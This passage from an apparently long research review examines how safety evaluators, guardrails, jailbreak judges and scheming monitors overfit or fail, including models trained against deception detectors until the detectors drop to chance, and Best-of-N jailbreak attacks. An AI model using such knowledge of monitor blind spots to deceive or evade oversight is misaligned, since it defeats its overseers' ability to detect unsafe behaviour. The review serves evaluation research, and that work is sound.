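The best bound is 46.8 percent, for a prompt whose test error was 11.2 percent. Madras and colleagues concede that this is probably too loose to use, but it came from only 150 to 300 examples, where the usual bounds exceed 100 percent. The prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which is highly predictable. The prompt tuned for accuracy listed protected characteristics and kinds of harm, and its error was 5.4 percentage points higher on the test comments than on the tuning comments. The prompts tuned for the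 bound showed no such gap. But the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the short prompts are more accurate.

These bounds assume that the comments are independent draws from the population and that the probabilities were set without the cases used to measure the error. Developers may fit the probabilities to other data, but this leaves fewer cases for the measurement, and the benefit may be small. Suppose a laboratory used a language model that gave each token of a 200-token edit a probability of one in seven. The edit's negative log probability would fall from 2,314 to about 390, but the bound on 400 transcripts would still be 70 points. The problem is usually worse for a trained classifier, which has so many adjustable parameters that standard bounds on its error are trivial.

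These bounds, like the earlier ones, are only upper limits. In experiments, AI agents compressed their research strategies into a few dozen tokens, which suggests that good strategies are often much simpler than the worst case allows. To test a prompt for overfitting directly, evaluators can compare its scores on the cases used to tune it with its scores on unused cases.

### Pasted examples and rules for one case

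Developers can paste missed transcripts into the prompt as worked examples, each with the correct verdict. The evaluator may then get those transcripts right only because they are in its prompt, as with the evaluator that stored the text of its misses, so developers should leave them out of the score. If developers choose only which 5 of the 400 transcripts to paste, in a fixed order, there are about 83 billion possible sets, and a union bound over them allows an error of 19 points on the remaining 395. This bound is much tighter than the one for 200 free tokens because picking five items from a list leaves less room for fitting than writing a paragraph does.

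Leaving the pasted examples out of the test creates another problem if they are all misses. If the invented laboratory pasted in all 80 transcripts that version 1 missed, the remaining 320 would be ones that version 1 caught. Even a perfect score on those could not show that the examples had helped the evaluator catch anything new.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how far a prompt can fit cases its writer has read, even when none are pasted into it. GPT-5 rewrote a prompt that a smaller model used to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law. When GPT-5 did not see the 64 test items, two rounds of rewriting raised accuracy on them from 68.8 to 73.4 percent, a gain of 3 correct answers. When it received the same items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3 percent, a gain of 17. This was a single run, but the difference is large, and the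 second procedure has the same structure as the repair loop.

Copying answers into a prompt doesn't always raise scores much, however. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used the automatic optimiser GEPA to rewrite the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. Nearly half the text of the winning prompts was an answer key, with training questions, their answers and the addresses of the sources. Yet the new prompts raised the average reward on those training questions by only 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.079 gain on unseen topics. The agent already passed the check for correct answers on 92 percent of the training questions, and the rest of the reward depended on the quality of its citations, so knowing the answers could add little. A safety verdict is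 closer to the hearsay task, where the score depended only on the answer, because an evaluator that recognises a transcript has everything it needs to give the right verdict.

A narrow rule can fit a case without copying it. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts broad and narrow rules for an object-counting task. An instruction to list each item before counting applies broadly, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes. Automatic optimisers tend to collect narrow rules because each criticism they receive concerns a particular failure.

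Fu and colleagues followed the prompt optimiser TextGrad on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects. Over 12 steps, its prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 on average. On harder versions with seven objects, accuracy fell from 42.0 percent with the starting prompt to 39.8 percent with the final one. Their own method discards corrections that seem tied to one example and discourages edits that make the prompt longer or narrower. With it, prompts ended at 160 tokens and accuracy at 47.0 percent. Prompt length doesn't fully explain the difference, since a third method produced even shorter prompts but reached only 43.9 percent.

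On fresh puzzles of the original kinds, the long TextGrad prompts did better than the starting prompt, by about 1 point on one kind and 5 on the other, so they had not overfitted in the sense used for the invented laboratory. Their weakness appeared when the puzzles changed to harder ones, although the comparison is not exact because a different model solved the original kinds. A laboratory that tested its evaluator on fresh transcripts from the same red team would therefore miss a weakness like this, which might matter as soon as the red team tried something else.

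### Measured gaps after ordinary tuning

The hearsay run that exposed the test items was a deliberate demonstration. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud kept the test items away from the optimiser and tuned prompts for law, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. The optimiser, GPT-5, had up to three rounds per prompt and worked from a few dozen cases. In the 17 runs where it returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 points on the test cases, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to new cases. A difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the shortfall, because each set is compared with its own starting score.

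From the second round on, GPT-5 received every validation case that an edit had fixed or broken, so these cases were closer to a development set. It had instructions not to reuse the scenario of any case it received, and the final prompts contained almost no copied phrases, but the gap still appeared. The gap was very small on the general knowledge questions, where the gains were 2.9 and 2.6 points, and much larger on everything else, where they were 15.0 and 8.9.

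The averages don't show how many verdicts changed. One hearsay prompt raised validation accuracy from 76 to 96 percent, but on the 49 test items it fixed seven answers and broke six, a net gain of one. Developers who rerun only the known failures would miss the new errors, so they should also test a repaired evaluator on cases it used to judge correctly.

The gap is larger for the research agent and has a different cause. Lumer and colleagues gave the optimiser 24 training tasks, chose the best of its candidates on 24 validation tasks, and tested that candidate on 500 tasks whose topics appeared in neither set. The average reward rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks and by 0.079 on the test tasks, so reporting the validation figure would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

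The change of topic explains only part of the gap, since the gain on new questions about the training topics was 0.112, still far below the validation gain of 0.202. The answer key doesn't explain it either, because the gain on the training questions was modest. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing a winner on a small, noisily judged set, and the arithmetic supports this. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across test tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123, a little under twice that error, and the optimiser had picked the best of several candidates. When they repeated the procedure with other random seeds, the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, as expected if much of it were luck.

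The optimiser read the training cases closely but gained no special advantage on them, while the score on the cases used only to choose a winner was badly inflated. Hiding cases from developers is not enough to prevent this inflation if there are only 24 cases.

Giving the optimiser less information did not help it generalise. In a separate comparison, Lumer and colleagues replaced its detailed feedback, which named the faults in each citation, with a single overall score. Performance on 120 unseen tasks rose by 0.075 with the detailed feedback and fell by 0.021 with the single score. They ran each version only twice, so both figures are rough. Still, the detailed feedback seems to have led the optimiser to general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim, that it did not find from the score alone.

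Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, found that three prompts agreed about equally well on new hospital notes and on the notes used to tune one of them. Murin wrote the prompts to extract the same facts from discharge summaries. Using 150 of these notes, a language model then revised one prompt to reduce its systematic disagreements with the other two. Two rounds cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin then locked the prompts and ran them once on 150 new notes. The median kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 on both sets.

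This is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Three prompts can agree on a wrong answer, so the study does not measure accuracy. Its headline figure is also a median over many fields and all three pairs of prompts, but the tuning loop rewrote only one prompt, to fix a limited number of disagreements. Those fixes could have failed on new notes without changing the median much. Murin does show that a tuning loop can leave overall behaviour stable on new cases. The loop ran for only two rounds and targeted patterns of disagreement instead of single notes, both of which would help.

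### Tuned judges and monitors

Most of these studies tune task prompts, which tell a model how to answer a question or write a report, rather than safety evaluators. The gaps they found may differ in size for safety evaluators. The hate speech classifier is close to a safety evaluator, and two other studies tune a judge or a monitor.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned a judge that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as sceptic, advocate and domain expert, discuss each claim, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. An optimiser rewrote the role prompts using 24 development cases. The original judge got 15 of these right, and two differently tuned versions each got 16. The original scored 53.3 percent on 120 held-out cases. One tuned version improved on this with 59.2 percent, while the other scored 50.8 percent, apparently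 slightly worse than the original.

A set of 24 cases could hardly have revealed this, because each case is worth 4.2 points and the standard error of a score near 67 percent is almost 10 points. Even 120 cases were barely enough. Repeated runs of the original judge varied by about 3 points, and the better version's advantage over it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the seven versions Ji compared. A second set of 120 cases gave a similar improvement of 5 points, which makes a real gain more plausible.

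Among other changes, the better version instructed the sceptic to reject a claim when support was missing, where the earlier prompt had let it abstain. On the held-out cases, it corrected seven verdicts, all of them abstentions, and spoiled none. The new wording acted much like a shift in the threshold, the kind of change that developers have, in theory, the least reason to distrust. The judge failed on another 49 cases with both the original prompts and every rewritten version.

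*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest study to the invented laboratory's situation. It tunes prompts for monitors that look for scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It selects the prompts using synthetic records of agents at work, then tests them on more realistic records. Choosing the best of a range of ready-made prompts worked well, and further refinement by people or an automatic optimiser generally left performance on the realistic records unchanged or worse. On inspection, the refined prompts seemed to exploit accidental features of the synthetic data.

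The difference between choosing a prompt and refining one fits the counting argument. One experiment in the study chooses among 15 prompts using 2,000 training records. For an ordinary error rate measured on all 2,000 records, the union bound limits the gap between the measured and true rates to 4 percentage points. The bound no longer applies once developers or an optimiser start rewriting the chosen prompt.

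But the result does not cleanly measure overfitting. With overfitting, the score on the tuning cases usually keeps rising while the score on fresh ones stalls. Here the score on the synthetic records did not improve significantly either. The test records also came from a different source, so the monitors may have done worse because the cases had changed rather than because the prompts fitted the old cases too closely.

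## Telling overfitting apart from other causes of missed failures

When an evaluator does well on old red team findings and badly on new ones, its developers need to know the cause, because the remedies differ. If the evaluator is overfitted, they need broader repairs and fresh test cases. If attackers have changed their methods, they need examples of the new methods. If the model under test has learned to produce outputs that the evaluator passes, the laboratory needs an evaluator that was not used to train that model.

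### Three causes and how to measure them

The overfitting gap measures overfitting alone only if the fresh cases come from the same source as the tuning cases. The source includes the red team, its methods, the model it attacked and the labelling rules. Keeping all of this constant is hard even for photographs, as the rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (two standard image collections) show.

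The effect of a distribution shift is the miss rate on fresh cases from a new team or method minus the miss rate on fresh cases from the old one. Both sets have to be fresh because, if the laboratory compared the new team's cases with the ones it used for tuning, it would count overfitting as part of the shift.

Training against the evaluator means using its verdicts to reward or penalise a model during training. The model may stop behaving unsafely, or its remaining unsafe behaviour may be mostly the kind the evaluator misses. To measure this, the laboratory gives two copies of a model otherwise identical training, but uses the evaluator's verdicts for only one. The same red team then collects harmful transcripts from both copies, and the laboratory compares the evaluator's miss rates on the two sets.

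Suppose the invented laboratory carries out all three comparisons, with 400 harmful transcripts in each set:

| Source of the 400 transcripts (invented) | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used for tuning | 8 | 2% |
| Fresh cases, same red team and methods | 60 | 15% |
| Fresh cases, new red team and methods | 100 | 25% |
| New red team, new model trained without the evaluator's verdicts | 108 | 27% |
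| New red team, same new model trained with the verdicts | 168 | 42% |

Of the 40-percentage-point rise, overfitting accounts for 13 points, the new red team for 10 and training against the evaluator for 15. The other 2 points, from the change of model, are well within sampling error. A laboratory with only the top and bottom rows would see the total rise but could not tell how much each cause contributed.

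The 10-point shift may mean that the new team's transcripts are harder for any evaluator, or that the repairs work only against the old team's methods. Running version 1 of the evaluator on both sets can help separate these explanations, because nobody tuned it on any of these transcripts. It missed 20 percent of the old team's cases. If it misses 28 percent of the new team's, the new cases are about 8 points harder to begin with, and the repairs have cut the miss rate by 5 points on the old methods and 3 on the new ones. That is a fairly broad repair, although 400 transcripts per set are too few to distinguish 5 points from 3. Even telling a miss rate of 15 percent from one of 20 percent reliably takes about 900 transcripts per set.

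People also have to find the harmful transcripts without the evaluator's help, because a team that reviews only what the evaluator flagged will never see the ones it missed.

An evaluator can also learn to recognise a source without memorising any of its cases, and fresh cases from that source won't reveal the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, several of which contain only one kind of prompt. All 520 prompts in AdvBench and all 400 in HarmBench are malicious, while all 1,000 in SoftAge are harmless. A classifier trained on a mixture of these can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It would also do well on a random sample held back from the same mixture, but could fail on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

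Leaving out a whole dataset at a time is a better test. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does this with models that predict when a guardrail, a classifier that blocks harmful requests, has made a mistake. On datasets left out of training, the predictors that learned from examples in a prompt were right about 10 to 26 percentage points more often than the guardrails. What these predictors learn about a guardrail's errors therefore partly carries over to new datasets. A version that kept a fixed general instruction did better than one without it, which *CorrectGuard* attributes to less overfitting to the attack types in the training data.

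### A guardrail study that mixes the causes

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the best performer overall, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young considers the pattern consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the guardrails trained on them, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

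Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets, not from poor generalisation. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through gets a much higher accuracy on the public set. The published figures are detailed enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each guardrail caught. The estimates below are ranges because Young doesn't report separate results for the 10 harmless new prompts.

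| Guardrail | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points mainly because the new set had few harmless prompts for it to pass. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 missed about half the harmful prompts in both sets, so it generalises well only in the sense that its miss rate stays about the same. Qwen3Guard's drop of 53 to 62 points is real, and far larger than the 8.2-point margin that Young gives for a set of 145 prompts.

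Overfitting is only one possible explanation for the gap. The public prompts that Young quotes mostly ask for something plainly harmful, while most of the new ones ask for information in a business or research setting. An evaluator could catch the plainly harmful requests and miss the others even if it had never trained on the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to test particular kinds of attack, which may have made them harder than a typical new attack. Young also acknowledges that the gap could reflect distribution shift, overfitting to prompt styles or differences in ability.

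Some of the labels are also debatable. Young lists "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" among the borderline prompts that a guardrail should refuse, although the answer is ordinary safety advice. Young's two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the guardrail's developers may have had a different policy in mind.

Separating the causes would require new prompts written in the style of the public collections. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of those, overfitting to the public prompts could not explain its drop. If it caught far fewer, overfitting or contamination would become the likely explanation. It would also help to test a guardrail of similar ability that had certainly never trained on the public prompts, because its results would show how much of Qwen3Guard's drop could come from harder prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B is a poor substitute because it catches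 so few harmful prompts, public or new, that its results have little room to get worse.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop, with the same ambiguity. A widely used detector called protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 examples from JBB-Behaviors. F1 combines how many attacks a detector catches with how often its alarms are right, so zero means it caught none. *GuardNet* treats the perfect score as evidence of memorisation, but also says that the missed attacks were published after the detector's release. Memorisation may therefore explain the first score, while the second may be low because the cases were of a new kind. JBB-Behaviors comes from JailbreakBench, which is one of the familiar public collections in Young's study, so whether a set of cases is fresh depends on the particular evaluator and its training data.

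### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) tests judges that nobody tuned during the study, so it mostly concerns distribution shift. It argues that developers validate judges on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, but researchers then use them on responses that attacks have distorted, that come from models with different writing styles, and that cover topics of varying difficulty. The study put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four models using several attack methods, and compared the judges' verdicts with human labels.

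The abstract and the conference's page for *A Coin Flip for Safety* give the number of labels as 6,642, while the introduction gives 6,442. The larger number is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. People rated 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages printed next to these counts appear to be swapped.)

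The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Four judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45 percent of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge labels a response harmful would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 percent, depending on the attack.

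These results cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so having people label every response would have cost too much. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the set, and it isn't surprising that other judges made many errors on them too. Judges that perform near chance here could be far more accurate over all responses. StrongREJECT's miss rate also can't be calculated from this study, because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

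The selection is more appropriate for studying attack success rates, because researchers compute those from flagged responses. They usually count an attack as successful on a request if a judge flags any of its attempts. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, it would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

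The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. It is cruder than the Rogan and Gladen formula because it does not account for harmful responses the judge misses, so the corrected rate could be too low. It also requires human labels for the same attack and model, because precision varies across attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If one in five flagged responses were really harmful and the errors were independent, ten flagged responses would include at least one real success about 89 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single flagged response.

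Another remedy is to use requests that judges find easier. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests, out of 100, on which judges were most accurate, which raises the judges' average accuracy from under 60 percent to 70 percent. But the researchers chose the requests by accuracy and appear to have measured accuracy on the same labels. If they used the balanced set, with about 27 responses per request, choosing the best 41 would raise the average by roughly 4 to 9 points even if every request were equally difficult. Testing judges on new responses to those 41 requests would give a better estimate. Dropping difficult requests could also make a judge look reliable because the benchmark no longer includes the harms it misjudges.

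The researchers also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one judge was right. It is useful for finding weaknesses, but those judges' accuracy on it doesn't measure their accuracy in general.

### Changed definitions of safety

An evaluator can also miss a new finding because developers have changed what counts as unsafe. The transcripts may be the same kind as before, but the correct verdicts are different. Developers usually respond by rewriting the definition in the judge's prompt, but *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that this often has little effect.

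One study tested 13 judges with a standard safety policy and two altered ones. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information about a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. The altered policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the judges' verdicts on a set of prompts in four languages, but they changed only about 5 percent. Removing the standard policy changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, which suggests they were mostly applying a boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training.

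Most of the judges could follow unfamiliar instructions in other circumstances, correctly applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges therefore seem to have difficulty with the altered policies because these conflict with what they already treat as unsafe. Weng and colleagues had earlier found that some judges do adapt, but they tested only four judges and one change, from a strict definition to a lenient one.

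A developer can check whether an evaluator is applying a new definition by running it with and without that definition on cases where the old and new definitions disagree. If the verdicts barely change, the new definition is having little effect. Without this check, the developer might conclude that the change failed to generalise when it had never taken effect.

### Models trained with the evaluator's verdicts

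Laboratories have a good reason to train on an evaluator's verdicts, since penalising unsafe behaviour can make it rarer. But this training can also make the evaluator worse at measuring the unsafe behaviour that remains. In the invented example, suppose that 2 percent of transcripts from the copy trained without the verdicts are unsafe and the evaluator misses 27 percent of those, or 5,400 per million transcripts. In the copy trained with the verdicts, 0.5 percent are unsafe and the evaluator misses 42 percent of those, or 2,100 per million. Training has made the model safer. But if the laboratory estimated the misses from the unsafe transcripts the evaluator caught, and assumed the miss rate was still 27 percent, it would expect about half as many as there really are.

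The copy trained without the verdicts is essential, because ordinary training can also change a model in ways that make a detector fail. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with detectors, describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models could cheat on coding tasks. The detectors read the models' internal activations for signs of deception. During training, their accuracy at telling cheating from honest work fell from nearly perfect to around chance, even when their verdicts weren't used in training. Using the verdicts did not make the activations change more. Someone who tested only a model trained with the verdicts might have blamed them for the failure, though ordinary training was enough to cause it.

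The result may not hold for every task. The models in this experiment could succeed honestly, and the review suggests that training on a detector's verdicts is riskier when honest success is much harder to find. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model for the behaviour the detector was looking for, and the verdicts did seem to contribute to the detector's failure.

A laboratory may also accidentally train against an evaluator. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a case where the measure was a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Redwood Research warns that such accidents can make later evaluations seriously misleading. To choose the right models for comparison, the laboratory needs a record of every evaluator whose verdicts it used in training, even by mistake.

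A stable overall score doesn't prove that such an accident was harmless. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's study of a similar accident. It describes a scenario in which the accident affects only about 15 in a million training transcripts, but those are the ones that would have revealed a serious problem. The average score for how well people can monitor the model would stay the same.

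### Selecting with a detector and training against it

Matt MacDermott argues that using a detector to choose between finished models is very different from training a model to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a review of the wider debate, summarises his example. A laboratory has a list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. It also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

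Suppose the laboratory picks ideas at random, trains a model with each and discards the models that fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned (90 out of 180), up from 10 percent before the test. The laboratory would need to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

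Now suppose that it penalises failure during training instead, and that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. All 1,000 models might then pass, including the 900 misaligned ones. Passing would no longer provide any information, and the probability that a passing model is aligned would be back to 10 percent. This is the extreme case, because it assumes that training teaches misaligned models to pass without making any of them aligned.

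A published reply accepts the arithmetic but challenges that assumption. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's selection example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9, or even. The 1/9 is the odds before the test, and the 9 is how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Training against the test can reduce the 9 to 1, which makes the test useless, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned. If that share rose from 10 to 60 percent, a passing model would have a 60 percent chance of being aligned. With these numbers, training against the test gives a better chance of an aligned model whenever it raises the share above 50 percent, but the laboratory would have no test left to check whether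 it had.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* treats the decision to train against a monitor as a trade-off between the benefit of training out unsafe behaviour and the risk of selecting for behaviour that is harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects experiments with mixed results, which were generally better when the detectors were stronger and more varied. It tentatively favours training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation. That seems the most sensible position, because a measure is more informative if it stays out of training, whether or not training on the others helps.

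MacDermott's 50 percent figure also depends on the training ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the ideas work, and otherwise 20 percent of them do. A random idea still has a 10 percent chance of success. But a laboratory that keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if none of the ideas work. The passing model has a 69 percent chance of being aligned if some ideas work and no chance if none do, which averages to about 35 percent. A long run of failures before the pass should lower the laboratory's confidence further.

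### Where selection becomes adaptive reuse

Selection is safer in MacDermott's example because a failed test affects only the decision to discard that model. But developers usually look at how the last model scored, adjust the training and test again. The test then influences what they build, even though no training algorithm uses its results.

Suppose the laboratory takes one training idea and tries up to ten small variations, stopping when one passes. The variations don't affect whether the model is aligned, but each gives the test a new, independent chance to make a mistake. An aligned model will almost certainly pass at least once. A misaligned model, with a 10 percent chance of passing each time, will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The probability that the passing model is aligned is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65), or about 15 percent, close to the original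 10 percent. If the test always gave the same verdict on all ten variations, the probability would stay at 50 percent, so the loss depends on how independent the test's errors are from one variation to the next.

This is the same problem as reusing 400 transcripts, except that the laboratory is choosing a model instead of an evaluator. The danger increases if developers read the transcripts that caused a failure and change the training to fix those particular cases.

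A different evaluator for the final check helps only if it makes different mistakes. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* recommends keeping some measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training, but warns that correlation is hard to measure. Two measures might share blind spots from the start, or training on one might weaken both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that shared blind spots are common among judges. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 percent to 17 percent on responses that all the other judges got wrong. In some cases the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a laboratory that trains a model with one judge could get the same wrong answer when it checks the model with another.

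## What Kaggle and other reused test sets show

The attack on coin-flip classifiers shows how severe overfitting can become, while studies of tuned prompts found smaller gaps on sets of a few dozen cases. Machine learning researchers have reused much larger test sets for years, often thousands of times, and several studies have measured how much this inflated their scores. The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, because its competitions also serve as experiments on reuse.

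### How a Kaggle competition works

The organiser of a Kaggle competition publishes labelled training data and a test set without labels. Kaggle divides the test cases into a public part and a private part, usually at random, and doesn't tell entrants which cases are in which. Entrants predict labels for the whole test set and can submit new predictions throughout the competition. Kaggle scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score, on a leaderboard that everyone can see. When the competition ends, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winners.

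The public part is therefore a validation set, and the private part is a final test set. Entrants get feedback only from the public part, so repeated submissions should inflate only the public score. If the division was random, both parts also come from the same population, and distribution shift cannot explain a difference between them. A model's public accuracy minus its private accuracy then estimates how much reuse inflated the public figure. (Entrants do have the unlabelled private cases and could adapt a model to them, but this was probably rare.)

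### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions and used one of five common metrics. The competitions had about 1.5 million submissions in total, with the most (132,097) in one on predicting loan defaults.

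They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In all but one competition, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. If entrants had overfitted heavily, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy levelled off. In 29 of the 34 competitions, the average gap was within about 2 percentage points of zero, and these gaps were as likely to be negative as positive.

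An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the best ones, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth by public accuracy. In two of the four accuracy competitions they describe in detail, which are those with the most submissions, the top submissions had almost the same public and private accuracy. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, their public accuracy was about 1 point higher than their private accuracy. In the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge, it was lower by a similar amount, although entrants had made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 recordings.

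Finally, they tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often randomly splitting the test cases would produce a gap at least as large. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common in the top tenth and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if reuse had caused them.

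This last test treats each submission as if it had its own random division, but all the submissions in a competition share one, and many come from the same software. A single unlucky division could therefore produce thousands of similar gaps. A gap can also be real but unimportant. The Allstate test set had 198,856 cases, so a gap of only 1 point is about four standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

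NeurIPS published the study in 2019 and also released its reviews. One reviewer suggested a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists but is mild. This seems a better summary than "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

For the other four metrics, Kaggle's data contain only total scores, which are not enough to calculate margins of error. Roelofs and colleagues had to judge those competitions mainly from the plots. Most looked like the accuracy competitions, with more scatter among the top submissions that could come from either overfitting or noise.

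Suppose 1,000 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, are scored on a public set of 10,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy by luck. With the same numbers, the coin-flip attack would gain about 10 points. Ordinary selection could therefore produce gaps of around 1 point, and entrants were evidently doing nothing like the attack. The number of submissions also overstates how much any one team could adapt, because many teams contributed to the total and each learned mainly from its own scores.

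### The exceptions

Some competitions did have large or irregular gaps. Roelofs and colleagues describe 19 of them in their appendices and give a likely cause for each.

| Metric | Competitions | Submissions (rounded) | Exceptions and their likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 | 149,000 | 5: three tiny test sets, two non-random divisions |
| AUC (how well scores separate two classes) | 40 | 717,000 | 6: four non-random divisions, one division known to entrants, one extra test set released by mistake |
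| MAP@K (quality of a ranked list) | 17 | 201,000 | 3: entrants knew the division |
| Logarithmic loss (penalises confident mistakes) | 15 | 228,000 | 1: two test stages with different data |
| Logarithmic loss, several classes | 14 | 220,000 | 4: three two-stage tests, one with no separate public set |

The three tiny test sets had 300, 418 and 500 cases, counting both parts. Scores on so few cases are noisy, and entrants can more easily work out which cases are public. Even so, Roelofs and colleagues doubt that reuse caused the gaps in the five accuracy exceptions, because the gaps were smaller among the very best submissions, where overfitting should be worst. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

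Setting aside the non-random divisions is harder to justify. In one competition, entrants had to interpret brain recordings from people they had no training data for. The test set had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and the organisers put different people in the public and private parts. Another reviewer argued that this was the right way to divide the data, because a useful model has to work on new people and a random division would have overstated its performance. In this reviewer's experience, reusing a test set is especially harmful when the cases are almost, but not quite, a random sample.

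The Kaggle study can't settle that point, because when the public and private parts of a test set contain different people, a gap between their scores can reflect both overfitting and distribution shift, and the scores alone can't separate the two. The finding of mild overfitting therefore applies mainly to large test sets divided at random. It also covers only classification, and Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether reuse does more harm in regression, where models predict a quantity.

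Their result is consistent with a later review of Kaggle data up to June 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*, in which Bönisch and Losaria (2025) conclude that entrants' models generalise well on average. The review adds only a little support, because they wrote it for a hackathon and it covers the platform's whole history.

### Rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

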